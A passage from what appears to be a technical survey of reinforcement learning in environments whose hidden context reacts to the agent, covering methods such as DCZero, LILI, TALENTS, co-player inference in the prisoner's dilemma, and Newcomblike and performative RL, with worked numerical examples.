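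The logistic version of the model makes the problem manageable by giving each context i a score σᵢ. Every step adds a contribution fᵢ(s, a, x), where x is the context that occurred, and earlier contributions fade by a factor α between 0 and 1:

σᵢ ← α · σᵢ + fᵢ(s, a, x),

P(context i) = exp(ησᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(ησₘ)), summed over the M scored contexts m.

Here η is a scaling constant, and the 1 in the denominator stands for one more context whose score is always 0. Two histories that end in the same state with the same scores have the same future, so the agent can replace its history with M numbers. With α = 0.99, a contribution takes 69 steps to halve.

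Planning with scores is still hard because the number of possible scores grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and the agent has to estimate the contributions from data. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore keep an interval for each score and plan for the most favourable scores within the intervals. They prove that the best choice gives every context worth more than some cutoff its highest score and every other context its lowest, so with M scores the planner needs to try only M cutoffs instead of 2^M combinations. Regret then grows with the square root of the number of episodes and the fourth power of their length. For episodes of 300 steps, the fourth power alone is about 8 billion, so the bound mainly shows that the growth is no longer exponential.

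They tested a neural version, DCZero, on simulated users built from MovieLens, a public film-ratings dataset. Each user had six sets of preferences, and which one was active depended on past recommendations. The agent made 300 recommendations per episode, each chosen from six films. In one setting, recommending films the user liked made the active preferences more likely to return, and in the other it made the user want something different. DCZero outperformed MuZero, a standard planning algorithm with a learned model, in both settings, and its advantage grew with α. A version of MuZero that used a transformer to process the last 30 observations did worse than plain MuZero unless α was very small, and was the best method only at α = 0.1.

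The window explains part of this. With α = 0.99, the last 30 steps carry only about a quarter of the total weight in the scores, while with α = 0.1 the last step carries 90 percent. The simulated users also followed the kind of rule that DCZero assumes, so the experiment does not test how DCZero handles people whose moods follow some other rule, such as losing interest after three similar films in a row.

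### Partners and opponents as contexts

Other people and agents are the most common source of reactive drift. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) treats the other agent's strategy as a hidden context that stays fixed during an interaction, then changes in response to what happened. Inference within an interaction is therefore as simple as in a hidden-parameter MDP. The paper's method, LILI, resembles LILAC, in which contexts change regardless of what the agent does. LILI instead predicts the next context from the whole of the last interaction and learns to maximise reward over many interactions.

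In a simple test, a hidden target moved one way around a circle if the agent finished inside it and the other way if the agent finished outside. LILAC learned to wait in the middle, while LILI learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target near the agent's starting point.

Two robot arms then played air hockey, and the striker always aimed away from where the other arm had last blocked. Like the worn corridor, a spot becomes useless next time once the agent has used it. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 percent for soft actor-critic, which learned to defend one half of the table. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, LILI got the striker to aim 41 percent of its shots there, close to the maximum of 50 percent for a striker that never repeats itself. Against an expert human, a version of LILI that predicted the opponent's behavior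 without trying to influence it blocked 29 of 40 shots, and soft actor-critic blocked 18. The full version was too brittle to use with people, because it blocked with the edge of its paddle and missed when they shot imprecisely.

An agent can also use its influence to make the context easier to predict. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) trains an agent to steer its opponent towards a strategy that stays the same.

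*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies the hidden-context idea to cooperation with strangers. The task is a version of the game Overcooked, in which two players prepare and deliver meals under time pressure. The method, TALENTS, works as follows:

1. Train a varied population of players and record them playing together.
2. Train an encoder to summarise each player's behaviour as a short vector, and a decoder to predict the player's actions from that vector.
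3. Group the vectors into clusters, each of which stands for a type of partner.
4. Train a cooperating agent with partners generated from the clusters, and tell it which type it is playing with.
5. With a new partner, keep a weight for each type, multiply it at every step by a factor that shrinks as the type's prediction gets worse, and then spread a small share of the total weight evenly over all types.

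Step 5 is almost the same as the predict-then-update rule with a constant switching rate. It lets the agent notice that a partner has changed, but it assumes that the chance of a change does not depend on the agent's actions. The formal model in TALENTS, however, allows both players' actions to cause these changes.

The table gives average team scores with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners, for agents trained on the most varied population. GAMMA also trains with generated partners but does not infer their type.

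| Kitchen layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Agent trained directly with the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the ring kitchen, TALENTS and the agent trained directly with the population score within the margin of error of each other. In the last layout, each player has fixed duties, and the researchers suspect that weak generated partners left the agent with too little reward to learn from. In another test, TALENTS adapted when a different partner took over halfway through the game, but a version without the sharing in step 5 kept its old belief and scored lower from then on.

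The researchers also recruited 119 people online, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with the other two agents. Judging by the test statistics, this comparison included about 86 people after inactive players were removed. TALENTS's guarantee for unfamiliar partners covers how well it predicts their actions, compared with the closest types it knows, but does not ensure a good team score. The researchers expect good cooperation only with partners who resemble those in the training data.

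Agents that summarise a partner's stable traits can adapt more slowly when the partner's behaviour changes. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) tested such agents in 50-round games against a scripted opponent that changed its behaviour partway through. They took longer to find the best response than agents without trait inference, probably because they gave too much weight to the opponent's earlier behaviour.

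An agent that adapts to its partner is part of the partner's context, and the partner can change that context through its own actions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with random fixed habits, and it had to work out from the moves which kind it faced. The researchers then froze one agent that had learned to adapt within a game and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, keeping it cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward.

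However, when two extorting agents trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents trained on the full mixture also ended up cooperating, while agents that were told their opponent's identity, or that trained only against another learner, ended up defecting. Inference thus made cooperation possible in these experiments, but it also left the frozen agent open to exploitation.

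### When others anticipate the policy

The partners discussed so far respond to what the agent has done, but others may also respond to what they know it will do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives either carefully or aggressively each day, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so the experiment shows that careful driving prevents accidents and takes only a little longer. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers cut them off and journeys take much longer. Randomising the action, which separated wear from weather, misses this effect because the other drivers respond to the car's policy.

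Suppose a rival robot reads this robot's program and blocks the corridor more often the more likely the program is to use it. If the program chooses the corridor with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6p, and the average reward is

p · (0.8 − 0.6p) + (1 − p) · 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p².

The robot's reward is highest, at 0.404, when p = 0.42. But at that point the corridor succeeds 55 percent of the time and the detour gives a reward of 0.3, so a robot that learns the value of each action will use the corridor more. The two routes become equally good only at p = 5/6, where the robot's reward is 0.3, the same as if it had never used the corridor.

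Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows this policy. They prove that agents which learn action values, keep exploring and increasingly choose the best-looking action can settle only on ratifiable policies. Such a policy may be far from optimal. In a version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can take one box or two, and a predictor fills the first box only if it expects the agent to leave the second. The best policy takes only the first box and earns 10, but the only ratifiable one takes both and earns 5. Some learners never settle on a policy. For example, a learner that almost always takes the best-looking route cannot hold p at 5/6, so it keeps switching between the corridor and the detour.

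Performative reinforcement learning studies the same problem for deployed systems such as recommenders and traffic routing. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates, like p = 5/6, and performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more in its own environment, like p = 0.42. The usual approach is to retrain on the latest data. With this approach, a robot in the blocked corridor example that starts on the detour finds the corridor clear, switches to it completely, finds it blocked and switches back, earning 0.25 on average.

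Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how reward changes when the whole policy changes slightly. At p = 5/6, both routes give a reward of 0.3, so the robot can't tell from comparing them whether to change p. Deploying p = 0.8 raises the average reward to 0.316, so the robot learns that it should lower p. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for random choices is strong enough to outweigh that response.

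In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) drops the smoothness condition but aims only for stability. The agent draws a policy at random from a mixture for each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. Even if the responses are arbitrary and abrupt, a simple learning rule finds a mixture that no small change would improve in the environments the mixture produces. Larger changes might still improve it, and Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture could gain at least a fixed amount from some other policy.

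| What moves the context | Example | Models that can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing within an episode | dry or icy floor | contextual, hidden-parameter and latent MDPs |
| Time alone | weather | hidden-mode and dynamic-parameter MDPs, run-length models |
| Past states and actions | worn floor | POMDP with an action-dependent context, dynamic contextual MDP |
| The policy itself | rival that reads the program | Newcomblike decision process, performative MDP |

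Environments in the last row can react to things the agent has never done. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines environments that simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agents also cover Newcomb-like problems. A record of past actions doesn't fully determine such a response, because two programs that have acted identically so far may still differ in what they would do next.

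An agent could still treat the response rule as a fixed hidden context. In the blocked corridor, this context is the two numbers 0.8 and 0.6. The robot can estimate both by trying two different values of p for a while each, and then calculate that 0.42 is best. This works only if its prior includes rules in which success depends on p.
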